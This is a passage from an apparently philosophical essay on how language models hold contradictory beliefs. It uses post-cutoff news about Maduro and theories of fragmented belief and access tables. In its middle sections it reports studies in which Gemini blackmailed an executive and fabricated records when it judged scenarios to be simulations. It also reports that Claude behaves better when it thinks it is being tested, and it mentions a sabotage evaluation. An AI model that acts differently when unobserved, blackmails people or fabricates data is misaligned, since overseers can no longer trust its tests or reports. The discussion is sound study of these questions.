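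A task with a different purpose would separate these readings. A lawyer who merely accepts a client's innocence won't hire the client as a babysitter. Similarly, if Gemini merely accepts the report of Maduro's capture in order to answer a question about it, it should go back to the older information in a later task where nobody asks about the news, such as addressing the letter to Caracas. If the talk of simulation is only a verbal habit, the letter should be no worse than one from a model that never talks that way. Kaufman's examples can't decide between the two readings because the task in all of them was to answer a user's question.

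### When the model has to act

Reports from users suggest that the problem affects models' work as well as their remarks. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a person using Google's coding tool to convert a website accepted Gemini's offer to add references about a current war. Every link the person checked was dead, because the model had made them up. Gemini's explanation was that it had treated 2026 as the future. This may be wrong, since models often invent links without being confused about the date, and a model's account of its own mistake may also be made up. Still, Gemini's ordinary chat service gave the same user several good, current links.

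Another user, in *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, showed the model a picture of a log with a date in 2026, and the model assumed that the log contained a bug. This mistake is a nuisance in conversation, but an agent with permission to edit the program might try to fix a working clock.

A model can state the correct date and still mistake past events for future ones. In *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, the model gave the current date as 3 April 2025 while reviewing a long document, then objected that the document referred to future events. Its examples included fires in January 2025 and web pages that the writer had consulted on 1 April. This resembles the mismatch between stated years and verb tenses.

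A different problem arises when the model acts on a mistaken reading of the request. Kaufman asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far. Gemini's reasoning concluded that the user wanted a forecast written as news, and it planned to draw on events scheduled for that year. An answer based on that plan could report that a summit or a rocket launch had taken place when it had been cancelled. The user would have no way of knowing that the model intended the report as a forecast.

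A model may also behave less ethically if it believes that its situation isn't real. In the first post of the same research series, Google DeepMind's team studied Gemini in three sets of invented scenarios. In the first set, the model has access to a clinic's patient records, some of them incomplete, and is told that they must be 100% complete before an audit. The honest course is to report the gaps. In the second, the model has to find a secret number using unreliable hints, but the answer is in a file that it could open. In the third, it has an opportunity to blackmail an executive who is about to delete it. The researchers used a second model to judge whether Gemini behaved ethically and, from its full reasoning, what kind of situation Gemini thought it was in.

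Gemini behaved unethically almost as often when it clearly identified the scenario as contrived as it did overall. It misbehaved less when it described the scenario as a trap or a safety test, and more when it described it as a puzzle or a simulation. In one run it wrote that it could "just invent plausible dates since this is a simulation".

These scenarios were invented, so Gemini's lax behavior harmed nobody, and the researchers point out that people also do things in games that would be wrong outside them. They also say that they found an association, not a cause. But if the link is causal, date confusion is much more serious than wasted computation. A hospital's real records from 2026 will contain 2026 dates, and a model that takes those dates as a sign of a simulation could fill in a missing entry just as easily.

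### When suspicion of a test is justified

Developers test their models in invented settings, and newer models often write that they suspect they are in one. That suspicion can be correct. For example, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It also examined whether the models could tell evaluation from deployment.

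The evidence differs from that in Kaufman's case. In the blackmail scenario, the executive is having an affair, only he can stop the deletion, the deadline is minutes away, and the chief executive is on a ten-hour flight. Gemini called this "a classic puzzle setup". This combination is far more likely in a test than in a real company's email, so it should greatly raise the probability of a test. A 2026 date should leave that probability about where it was. In 2026, both tests and real conversations will usually carry that date, so the likelihood ratio is near 1.

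Justified suspicion also doesn't change a model's beliefs about the wider world. A model can think that the executive is fictional and still believe that the year is 2026, that Maduro is in custody and that GPT-5.2 exists. Gemini wrongly extended a doubt about its situation to public facts, which would be the same whether or not anyone was testing it.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort the results even when it is correct. Google DeepMind's team cites evidence from Anthropic that Claude Opus misbehaves less when it says that it is being evaluated, and more when researchers suppress that awareness by altering its internal activity. Tests may therefore make its behavior look better than it is in real use. Gemini's results could be misleading in either direction, because it behaves worse if it takes the test for a game. To interpret how often a model mentions tests, researchers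 therefore also need to know how often it does so in ordinary conversations, where the suspicion is false, and what it thinks the test is for.

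## How can one mind hold beliefs that contradict each other?

A person can know a fact and fail to act on it, much as a language model can report Maduro's capture and then address a letter to him as president. Since the early 1980s, several philosophers have explained the human case by saying that a mind's information is divided into fragments, each guiding only some of the person's actions. They were responding to problems with a simpler account of belief.

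### One map for everything

On the simpler picture, a person's beliefs work like a single map. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, traces the idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who called belief a "map by which we steer". Theorists can represent the map as a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things could be. To believe that it is raining is then to have ruled out every world in which it isn't raining. They can also represent the map as a credence function, which gives each claim a probability. In either case, they explain an action by combining the map with the person's desires. For example, someone whose map shows rain and who wants to stay dry takes an umbrella. The same map has to explain everything else the person deliberately does at that time.

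Egan describes a woman called Lucille who can't recall the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but, when asked whether it was Gretl, replies "Yes, of course". Both answers require the same information. If Lucille's credence in "Gretl" is high, she should be able to answer the first question, and if it is low, she shouldn't be so sure about the second. A middling credence would predict a hesitant guess both times.

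In another of Egan's cases, which he heard from a friend, the power goes out while someone is watching a film. The viewer decides to check email instead, goes upstairs to turn on the computer, and is embarrassed when nothing happens. The viewer went upstairs deliberately, so a belief that the computer would work ought to explain the action. But the viewer also knew that the power was out and that computers need electricity, and would have said so at once if asked. Someone who knew nothing about electricity would also have gone upstairs, but would have been puzzled rather than embarrassed.

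In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the Princeton philosopher David Lewis recalls that he used to think Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. The first two beliefs put the street and the railroad at least 50 degrees apart, which contradicts the third. There is no possible world where all three are true, so no set of possible worlds can represent what Lewis believed.

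Egan describes how Lewis might have behaved. When someone asks him which way is north, he points across the street if he is on Nassau Street and along the tracks if he is on the train. Wherever he is, he says the street and the tracks are parallel, and he walks at right angles to them to get from one to the other.

Lewis, as Egan imagines him, acts on one consistent picture of Princeton when he is on the street and a different consistent picture when he is on the train. A single map containing contradictions would not explain this behavior. It is hard to say what a person with such a map would do, since no action would satisfy anyone's desires in an impossible town. Perhaps they would be baffled everywhere, or choose directions at random.

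### Lewis and Stalnaker on fragments

Lewis explained the contradiction by proposing that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments and that different situations brought different fragments into use. One fragment included the belief that the street ran east–west, and the other included the belief that the railroad ran north–south. Both included the belief that the street and the railroad were parallel. Each fragment was therefore consistent on its own.

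Lewis's paper was mainly about logic. In classical logic, a contradiction implies everything. For example, if the railroad runs north–south, then either the railroad runs north–south or the moon is made of cheese. Add the premise that the railroad does not run north–south, and it follows that the moon is made of cheese. Some logicians wanted to restrict the rules of inference to prevent this. Lewis kept the rules but required the premises of an argument to come from a single fragment. Since the two contradictory claims never occur in the same fragment, they can't be used together to prove that the moon is made of cheese. For the same reason, Lewis said that he had believed each of the three claims but had never believed them as one combined claim.

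When the fragments came together, he concluded that the street and the railroad both run roughly northeast–southwest. He kept the belief both fragments shared and gave up the other two. So repairing a divided mind can require correcting both fragments rather than choosing the better one.

In *Inquiry*, Robert Stalnaker gives a further reason to divide belief into fragments. If beliefs are sets of possible worlds, then everyone believes every theorem of arithmetic, because the theorems are true in every world, and everyone also believes everything that follows from their other beliefs. This is called the problem of logical omniscience. Fragments help with the second part of the problem, because a person who believes "if P then Q" in one fragment and P in another may never conclude Q. The viewer in the power cut is an example. On Stalnaker's view, such a person can be in two stable belief states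 at once, each of which shows in different situations, without wavering between opinions.

Egan compares a divided mind to an atlas, an image he takes from the philosopher Seth Yalcin. A complete description of such a mind has to say which map guides which activity, and in what circumstances. Someone could have the same two maps as Lewis but use them the other way around, and so behave differently. Listing which map the person uses at each time wouldn't be enough, because people can use different maps for different activities at the same moment. In a case adapted from Stalnaker, a student called Ron plays excellent chess while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games.

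### Access tables

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, start with the reverse phone book, which lists subscribers by number instead of by name. In the early 1980s, hackers prized these books because they could look up who had a given number and use the name to win that person's trust. An ordinary phone book contains the same entries, but finding the name for a number could mean reading hundreds of pages. Similarly, a person may be able to recall a fact when asked one question but not when asked another. Elga and Rayo describe a man called Jack who can immediately say that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H but can't name the person in 23-H.

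Their access tables pair each situation with the information that is immediately available to the person in it. One of their examples is a crime witness who confidently picks bearded men out of lineups but, working with a police artist, confidently produces a sketch of a man without a beard. They imagine a second witness who does the reverse. Here is a simplified table for both:

| Situation | Information the first witness can use | Information the second witness can use |
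|---|---|---|
| Picking the culprit from a lineup | He had a beard | He had no beard |
| Helping an artist to draw him | He had no beard | He had a beard |

Neither witness hesitates, so it would be wrong to call them uncertain. "Confused about the beard" and "believes that he had a beard and also that he didn't" each describe both witnesses equally well, so a detective needs the table to work out which man each witness is likely to pick.

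The rows can also differ in what the person does rather than in what someone asks. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with visual agnosia, a disorder of visual recognition, who can't hold a card at the same angle as a slanted slot but immediately turns it to the correct angle when she goes to put it in.

A table doesn't show how the mind stores its information. Elga and Rayo use an analogy from Rohit Parikh, who pointed out that book buyers may care only how quickly a book arrives, not whether the seller had it in stock or printed it to order. The same kind of table can therefore describe creatures with very different minds, and perhaps a language model.

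Elga and Rayo argue against replacing access tables with the claim that Jack has no belief about apartment 23-H until someone mentions Beatrice Ogden. They ask what lets him gain this belief so easily. If nothing about him beforehand does, then his memories aren't part of his state of mind. If a memory does, and only some questions retrieve it, then anyone defending the claim has to specify which questions, which is the same information an access table contains. This is a good argument for using tables to describe people, but it doesn't show that memory itself is divided into compartments.

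### Choosing by the credences of the moment

Later, Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turned access tables into a theory of decision. Each row now contains a credence function. In situation c, a person should choose the action a with the highest expected utility according to that row:

EU(a) = Σ P_c(w) × U(a, w)

Here P_c(w) is row c's credence in the possible world w, and U(a, w) is how good the result of a would be in that world. If a table has only one row, this is the standard rule for maximizing expected utility.

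In the power cut example, suppose that reading email is worth 10 to the viewer, a wasted trip upstairs is worth −2, and staying put is worth 0. When the film has just been interrupted and the viewer isn't thinking about the house's wiring, their credence that the computer will work is 0.95. Going upstairs then has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 2 = 9.4. If someone had just asked about electricity, the credence might be 0.01, and the expected utility would be 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 2 = −1.88. Under the rule, the viewer should go upstairs in the first situation and stay put in the second, although they have learned nothing new about the house.

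### How much logic must each row respect?

Elga and Rayo also want to allow for people who aren't logically omniscient. Suppose Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Dr. Watson solves a very hard logic problem by noon. With seconds left, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. Clearly, it is reasonable for him to look at it. But standard probability theory gives every logical truth a credence of 1, so it treats Watson as already certain of the answer and reading the note as a waste of effort.

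Dropping the rules of probability altogether would allow too much. A person could then think it more likely to be sunny and windy than to be sunny. It might seem enough to enforce only the obvious implications, but obvious steps can add up to a conclusion that isn't obvious at all, as they do in many proofs. If each sentence in a chain obviously implies the next, a single credence function q that respects every step must satisfy

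q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

It therefore respects the implication from the first sentence to the last, however hard that is to see.

Elga and Rayo avoid this by spreading the obvious steps over different rows. Their local coherence assumption applies the rules only to the sentences that a person has in mind in a given situation, which they call salient. If A and B are salient in situation c, then:

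P_c(not A) = 1 − P_c(A)

P_c(A or B) = P_c(A) + P_c(B) − P_c(A and B)

P_c(A and B) ≤ P_c(A), and likewise for B

A person can therefore have a long sentence in mind without seeing what follows from its parts. In another example, Moriarty's associate offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if this sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

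The first part of the sentence is true exactly when it is sunny, the last part is true exactly when it is windy, and the middle part rules out it being both sunny and windy at once. So the sentence is a contradiction, but Watson doesn't see this immediately.

Elga and Rayo treat thinking about part of the sentence as an action with its own expected utility. Suppose Watson starts with a credence of 0.2 that the sentence is true. Betting immediately is worth 0.2 × £95 − 0.8 × £5 = £15 to him. Working out the answer first, and betting only if the sentence is true, is worth 0.2 × £95 = £19, so he should think first if the effort costs him less than £4. In the model, each step of thinking makes a little more logical information available in every row, until he sees the contradiction and declines the bet.

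Each row assigns coherent credences to possible worlds. Elga and Rayo allow for doubt about a contradiction by including worlds where words such as "and" have a different meaning. Watson then doubts whether the sentence, as a string of words, is true. This makes ignorance of logic look rather like ignorance of language. They reply that a person's beliefs depend on the whole table, and that a table can predict everything expected of someone with a false mathematical belief even if no row gives that belief a high probability.

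Local coherence is still a demanding standard for people. Elga and Rayo credit the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci with the example of a poker player who knows that the chance of an ace is 4/52, of a heart 13/52, and of the ace of hearts 1/52. If "ace" and "heart" are both salient, local coherence requires the player's credence in "an ace or a heart" to be exactly 16/52, which many sensible players wouldn't have worked out.

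### When is it reasonable to be divided?

Nobody needs everything they know for every decision. Egan points out that a driver in Baltimore has no use for beliefs about the streets of New Brunswick, so a mind with limited attention does well to leave them out. If some of a person's beliefs come from an unreliable source, keeping them separate can also prevent them from misdirecting everything else the person thinks and does.

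A divided mind can fit the evidence better than a unified one. Egan considers someone whose evidence strongly supports a claim. If this person believes the claim for some purposes and suspends judgment for others, their divided mind fits the evidence better than a unified mind that disbelieves the claim for every purpose.

Leaving information out is easier to defend than keeping contradictory information. Beliefs about Baltimore and New Brunswick can all be true, whereas at least one of Lewis's pictures of Princeton had to be false. The contradiction probably did him little harm, since both pictures correctly showed the street and the railroad as parallel, and he could rely on that to walk between them. It would have mattered more to a visitor who asked him the way north.

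The viewer who went upstairs during the power cut failed to put together what they knew, because the missing fact was decisive and a moment's thought would have supplied it. But the choice was reasonable under the decision rule. By the credences in that row, going straight upstairs was worth 9.4. Stopping to think first would have been worth at most 9.5, since it would only have saved a wasted trip that seemed 5% likely. Thinking was therefore not worthwhile if the effort outweighed a gain of 0.1. The fault must therefore lie in the table, because the viewer should have had the missing fact available in that situation. Egan is unsure whether to call this kind of fault irrational or some other failing.

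Repeated mistakes are harder to excuse. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), describes a man called Ben who reads that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He drives to the bridge anyway on each of the next two mornings. The first mistake might be excusable, because it comes from a habit that usually saves him effort. By the second, he has good reason to make sure he will remember the closure when he drives.

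As Egan notes, new evidence often changes only some of a person's fragments. If it changed all of them equally, they would grow more alike over time, and Lucille could have recalled Gretl's name once she learned it. There are well-developed rules for updating a single credence function on new evidence, but not for deciding which fragments to update.

People with divided beliefs can also accept combinations of bets that lose money whatever happens. Some philosophers still think rational beliefs can contradict each other. Their usual example is an author who believes every claim in her book but also believes the book contains a mistake. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, argues that this author's rational beliefs aren't really inconsistent. If that is right, the example doesn't support tolerating contradictions like Lewis's.

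### Do fragments explain anything?

Norby, in *Against fragmentation* (2014), suspects that talk of fragments only redescribes the behavior it is supposed to explain. According to the theory, a person acts on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. But Norby argues that the theory gives no account of what makes a fragment active, except that it is guiding what the person does. If so, the theory amounts to saying that people act on a belief when they act on it. Psychologists could discover which circumstances bring particular beliefs into use, but those discoveries would then explain the behavior, and the word "fragment" would add nothing.

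Norby also doubts that fragments correspond to anything in the mind. Whether people retrieve a memory depends on how recently they used it, how often they have rehearsed it and what cues are present, all of which vary from one memory to the next. For example, you might recall the capital of Oregon only when you see the letters "Sal". Many psychologists think that the brain has a separate system for knowledge about animals, but a picture of an octopus can bring back facts about octopuses without bringing back facts about spiders. Fragments would therefore not match the systems that psychologists describe. Bendana and Mandelbaum disagree, arguing in *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021) that evidence from cognitive science supports fragmented storage over a single web of beliefs.

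Elga and Rayo don't have to take a side in this dispute, because access tables don't specify how information is stored. But they still have to explain why a table is more than a list of behavior, since a table with a separate row for every question could fit anything a person did. They require rows fine enough to capture most of the person's rational behavior but coarse enough to describe it systematically.

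That requirement is vague, but a table that meets it can still turn out to be wrong. The first witness's table predicts that she will pick a bearded man from a lineup she hasn't seen yet. If she picks a beardless one, someone has to revise the table, and if every new test forces another revision, the table has no predictive value. Egan considers how to limit the number of fragments an open and urgent question.

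Norby's last objection concerns acceptance, the attitude of going along with a claim for some purpose. Suppose you tell me a man with a gold tooth stole your hat. I know the tooth isn't gold, but I talk as if it were, to keep the conversation going. If believing something only meant acting in some circumstances as if it were true, I would count as believing the tooth is gold.

However, in that conversation I can still use the information that the tooth isn't gold, which, together with my wish not to interrupt, explains what I say. If you offered me a bet that the tooth was gold, I would refuse it. Lewis, standing on Nassau Street, would presumably have bet that the street ran east–west. So although we both act as if something false were true, the two cases differ in what information is available at the time.

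### Divided beliefs or slow thinking?

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* agrees that people can't always use the information they have but denies that their beliefs are therefore divided. It builds on an objection by the philosophers Bjerring and Tang. Suppose a student sees, in the same situation, that one formula implies a second and that the second implies a third. If the student's credences in that situation are coherent, they already include the first formula's implying the third, but the student may not have noticed this. Dividing the student's beliefs further doesn't help, because the problem arises within a single situation.

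The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar objection on his blog with the example of a bad chess player. The player considers all the relevant information, both the rules and the position of the pieces, and still chooses the worse move.

The article attributes such failures to how a mind processes its information. Its example is a machine that checks whether one formula implies another by transforming one into the other, step by step, within a time limit. The machine can get from the first formula to the second, and from the second to the third, but runs out of time when it tries to get from the first to the third. This can happen even if the machine has only one set of beliefs. Stalnaker accepted that limits on computation explain some failures of this kind, while the article proposes that they explain all of them.

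It even applies this explanation to Lewis. If he had a consistent fragment in which an east–west street is parallel to the railroad, that fragment would also imply that the railroad doesn't run north–south. We would then expect him to have sometimes acted as if it didn't. But perhaps he never did, and simply hadn't drawn the conclusion.

Asking Lewis, on Nassau Street, which compass direction the railroad ran could have distinguished the two accounts. On the fragmentation account, he should have answered "east–west" if the east–west fragment was guiding him. On the processing account, he might well have answered "north–south", or started to answer and then noticed the problem. His paper doesn't describe his behavior in enough detail to decide between the accounts.

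The processing account works better for the student and the chess player, who fail to reach a conclusion from information they are already considering. It is less convincing for the crime witness. A time limit could explain why she describes the culprit slowly or not at all, but not why she confidently describes a different man. Lineups and sketches might draw on different stored images, but that explanation would divide her information by situation, just as the access table does.

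### What does a divided person believe?

Lewis thought that a person believes whatever is true according to at least one fragment. By that rule, he did hold contradictory beliefs about Princeton. Elga and Rayo use a crossword example to reject this kind of rule. A solver knows the word "dreamt" and how to spell it, but can't think of any word that ends in "mt". While she is stuck, the row she is using gives low credence to the claim that "dreamt" is a word with that spelling, and so high credence to its negation. On the one-fragment rule, she would believe that "dreamt" is not such a word, which is absurd. Requiring every row to agree would also be wrong, since it would mean that she doesn't know the word at all.

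They instead ascribe a belief to a person whose table predicts enough of the behavior people expect from someone with that belief. They take this standard from Schwitzgebel, who thinks that sometimes neither "yes" nor "no" is quite the right answer to whether someone believes something. His main example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is more surprised when a Black student makes a clever comment than when a white student does, and she needs more evidence to believe that a Black job applicant is bright.

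Some philosophers say that Juliet believes what she argues for, and others say that she believes what her behavior suggests. She might also switch between the two beliefs, or hold both. Schwitzgebel calls her an in-between case and compares her to a woman who is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. It would be misleading to call that woman simply honest or simply dishonest, so it is best to describe when she tells the truth. An access table could describe Juliet in a similar way.

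The comparison with honesty doesn't account for contradiction, though. A man who is stubborn on weekdays and compliant on weekends, another of Schwitzgebel's examples, isn't contradicting himself, whereas Lewis was. In the blog post *How In Between Cases of Belief Differ* (2015), Schwitzgebel admits that his account struggles to explain what has gone wrong in many in-between cases. Fragmentation can explain what went wrong for Lewis and the witness, because their fragments represent the same street or the same face in incompatible ways.

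It is less clear whether the answer also works for Juliet. The philosopher Tamar Gendler would call her reactions automatic responses rather than beliefs, like those of a traveler who knows she left her wallet at home but still reaches for it to put away some borrowed cash. Elga and Rayo note that a simple access table can describe the traveler's behavior, but concede that tables may not suit other automatic responses, which can be less stable or hard to explain as rational actions. Schwitzgebel thinks a rational argument at the right moment might interrupt one of Juliet's racist reactions. If it did so by changing her estimate of the student, her reaction would be more like a belief than a habit, and it would contradict what she argues for.

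## Is a conflicted model one believer, several, or none?

An access table can describe a language model even if the model believes nothing. To say that a model believes Maduro is in US custody, we also need a test for belief and a decision about what to apply it to. "The model" could mean the trained weights, one run on one conversation, or the character the weights produce in that conversation.

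### Four conditions for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the network. They note that one can test a person's beliefs by offering a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, but a model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, read and change everything that happens inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore ask whether the model internally marks claims as true or false and uses those marks in producing text. Probes are one way to look for such marks, and the paper sets four conditions for counting a representation as belief-like, each of which can be met to varying degrees.

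The first is accuracy, meaning that the marks should be mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. A model with a 2024 cutoff may mark "Maduro governs Venezuela" as true in January 2026, but this doesn't count against it, because its training data predates the change. Once the news report is in its context, the claim that he is in custody becomes a fair test. But accuracy alone is not enough. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined a probe that sorted true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe had apparently found a feature that correlated with truth in the original statements.

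Coherence requires the marks to be logically consistent and to stay the same when only the wording changes. If the model marks "Maduro is in US custody" as true, it should mark "Maduro is not in US custody" as false and "US forces are holding Maduro" as true. Coherence alone is also too weak a condition, because other properties are about as coherent as truth. A mark that meant only "stated in the report" would pass these checks, provided the report didn't contradict itself.

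Uniformity requires one method of reading a model's internal marks of truth to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity, since researchers have found different "truth directions" for positive and negative statements about cities. In the Venezuelan case, a probe trained on facts stored in the weights should also work on claims the model has just read. If the report's claims needed a separate probe, the model might only be recording what the report says without believing it.

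The last condition, use, is that the model draws on its marks when it produces text. Researchers can check this by changing the marks. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If pushing its mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false makes it recommend a newspaper instead, it was using that mark. Researchers could also push the mark for "Maduro is in custody" toward false. If that changed the model's answer about the news but not its letter to "President Maduro", the model would be using the mark for only the first task.

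The salutation alone is weak evidence, because someone could think that Maduro is in custody and still legally president. A letter inviting him to open a trade fair in Caracas next week would be a better test. If the model wrote that too, the state that guides its answers would not be guiding its plans, so that state would be belief-like only to a limited degree.

### Belief as whatever predicts behavior

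Interpretationists don't require a model to have any particular internal feature in order to have beliefs. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied this view to ChatGPT in 2025. According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the view holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behavior well enough. The attributed beliefs should be coherent and fairly simple. Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) adds that very simple creatures could have beliefs in this sense, without consciousness or intelligence.

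Goldstein and Lederman assume that a chatbot wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to achieve the goals in its prompt. Given those desires, the belief that Maduro is in custody predicts the model's answer about the news, and the belief that he is in office predicts the invitation to Caracas, but neither belief predicts both. An interpretationist would have to attribute different beliefs to the model for different tasks, which is reasonable only if a few such divisions predict a lot of its behavior.

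The two tests can give different results. If hundreds of unrelated mechanisms made a model behave sensibly about Venezuela, interpretationists would say it had beliefs, but Herrmann and Levinstein would find no single representation to call a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both internal representations and dispositions to act. This seems wise, because each kind of evidence has misled researchers who relied on it alone.

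Some philosophers reject the question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words have literal meaning only if the model has certain kinds of intention, and that it can't plausibly have them. On their view, the answer and the letter don't contradict each other because neither has literal meaning, but the letter would still be a problem for the user. A more familiar objection is that a model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its method. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. This reply shows only that a text predictor could have beliefs.

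*Fictionalism about Personas* takes a middle position, treating the assistant in a chat as a fictional character that the model generates. On this view, the assistant believes that Maduro is in custody only in the way that Sherlock Holmes believes his client is lying, and the letter is a continuity error. This lets us talk about the assistant's beliefs without attributing beliefs to the model, but it doesn't explain why the error occurred. To explain that, we would still have to find out which information the model used when it wrote each part of the story.

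### Why should a model be coherent at all?

Calling the letter a mistake assumes that the model's states ought to agree with one another. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) question this assumption in *Are Language Models Rational?* They argue that beliefs are judged by whether they are true. You can imagine that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't, but it would be a mistake to believe it. The internal states of a model fresh from pre-training are judged instead by whether they help predict the training text, which is full of contradictions. People's beliefs should be consistent because the world they learn from contains no contradictions, but a model that reproduces contradictory text is doing what its developers trained it to do.

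They reply that most models people use have had further training. If developers reward truthful answers, the states behind those answers acquire the new function of getting things right. Two contradictory claims can't both be true, so a model that aims at truth should avoid holding both. Hofweber and colleagues admit that this reply has a gap, because human raters reward what they believe to be true. A rater in 2024 would have rewarded the answer that Maduro was president. The gap seems tolerable, since a child's teachers also make mistakes and the child's beliefs still aim at truth.

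They extend the argument to degrees of belief. To get a model's credence in a claim p, they propose asking "Is it the case that p?" and computing

cr(p) = as(p) / [as(p) + ds(p)]

Here as(p) is the total probability of replies that assent to p, and ds(p) is the total for replies that dissent. The definition excludes replies that avoid the question. Suppose p is the claim that US forces captured Maduro, and the model gives 0.60 to some form of "yes", 0.15 to some form of "no" and 0.25 to evasions. Its credence in p is 0.60/0.75, or 0.8. If asked whether it is true that they did not capture him, the model might give 0.30 to "yes" and 0.45 to "no", for a credence of 0.4. The two credences add up to 1.2, which the definition allows.

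If a model's credences are supposed to be accurate, there is still a reason to avoid incoherence. The Brier score measures how far credences are from the facts by adding up the squared differences between each credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better.

| Credences in "captured" and "not captured" | Score if he was captured | Score if he was not |
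|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

The second pair is closer to the truth whatever happened in Caracas. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that any credences that break the rules of probability have an alternative like this, which obeys the rules and is closer to the truth in every case.

Contradictory answers remain hard to interpret because a model with both kinds of training is subject to two standards. It may contradict itself because it falls short of coherence or because it accurately learned contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest pre-training models on text whose coherence researchers control. In a companion study, they found that a model's probabilities tracked the incoherence of such text.

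They are less convincing about learning. They hold that rules for updating on evidence don't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for one. But they allow that people get evidence from what others tell them, and a model gets information from a retrieved news report in much the same way. If no such rules applied, a model could ignore the report of Maduro's capture without making a mistake, as long as its other beliefs were coherent.

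Their formula also doesn't specify which credence counts as the model's. The model's credence in the capture might be 0.8 with the report in its context and 0.05 without it, and the choice between them depends on what the believer is.

### Whose belief would it be?

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire", which leave open whether a model has real beliefs and desires, and asks which entity has the quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Beckmann and Butlin go through the possible answers.

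Chalmers rejects the weights, the most obvious candidate for the believer, because they don't change during a conversation and they produce very different behavior in different contexts. If the weights were the believer, the report of Maduro's capture would not change any beliefs. The weights were already disposed to produce "in custody" after a report like that and "in office" without one, and they still are when the conversation ends. A particular computer is no better a candidate, because a service may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and each machine handles many conversations at once.

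An instance fits the case better, wherever its computing happens. The instance has processed the report, so it could have learned from it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that too little connects one step of a conversation to the next, apart from the written transcript. Beckmann and Butlin answer that attention carries much more than the transcript. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens, or 64,000 separate links. They also cite an experiment in which Claude, writing a rhyming couplet, activated the word "rabbit" before it began the line that ended with that word. This is at least something like an intention that lasts for several words.

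Chalmers prefers to treat the thread as the believer, and the thread continues even if the service switches to a different model partway through. If one model reads the report and answers "in custody", and a second takes over and drafts the letter, then on Chalmers's view a single believer has contradicted itself. Beckmann and Butlin would count two believers, because the second model has to reread the transcript and build its own internal states.

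They also take seriously the idea that the believer is a persona, a stable character such as the helpful assistant. One version ties each mind to a persona within one conversation. Another treats all conversations with the same persona as part of one mind. If one user credibly reports an event after the cutoff and another credibly reports something incompatible, that mind believes both. Beckmann and Butlin compare the conversations to branches and think contradictory branches are no stranger than a person who believes different things at different times.

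A small experiment suggests that a persona persists partly through the internal states a model stores from its earlier turns. Researchers took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to present itself as a conscious being, then edited the stored states from its own turns without changing the text. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials with the original states and a "language model" in all ten with the edited ones.

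| Believer | What the report does | What the letter shows |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Nothing | The old information, which the weights never lost |
| One instance | May teach it that Maduro is in custody | A division within that instance |
| A thread, if the model changes before the letter | May teach the thread | A division within one believer made of two instances |
| A persona in one conversation | The same as for the instance, if the character doesn't change | The same as for the instance |
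| A persona across all conversations | May teach one branch | A division within that branch, besides any between branches |

The instance seems the best choice of believer for studying knowledge conflict. It is the smallest candidate that has information from both the weights and the retrieved news report, so the two can contradict each other within it. The persona matters more when a conversation changes the character, which a news report should not do.

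### An access table for the model

Choosing a believer also determines which rows belong in one access table. If the believer is an instance, the rows are situations in a single conversation after the model has read the report. Each cell below gives the information about Maduro that the instance can use.

| Situation | Learning | Fragmentation | Pretense | No settled view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks where Maduro is | In custody | In custody | In office, though the report has him in custody | Depends on the wording |
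| The user asks for a letter to the president and doesn't mention the news | In custody | In office | In office | Depends on the wording |
| The user asks what is really true, apart from what the report says | In custody | In custody | In office | Depends on the wording |

An instance that has learned from the report can use the new information in every row. A fragmented instance responds differently across rows but consistently within each one, so it will invite Maduro to Caracas every time and also correctly say where he is every time.

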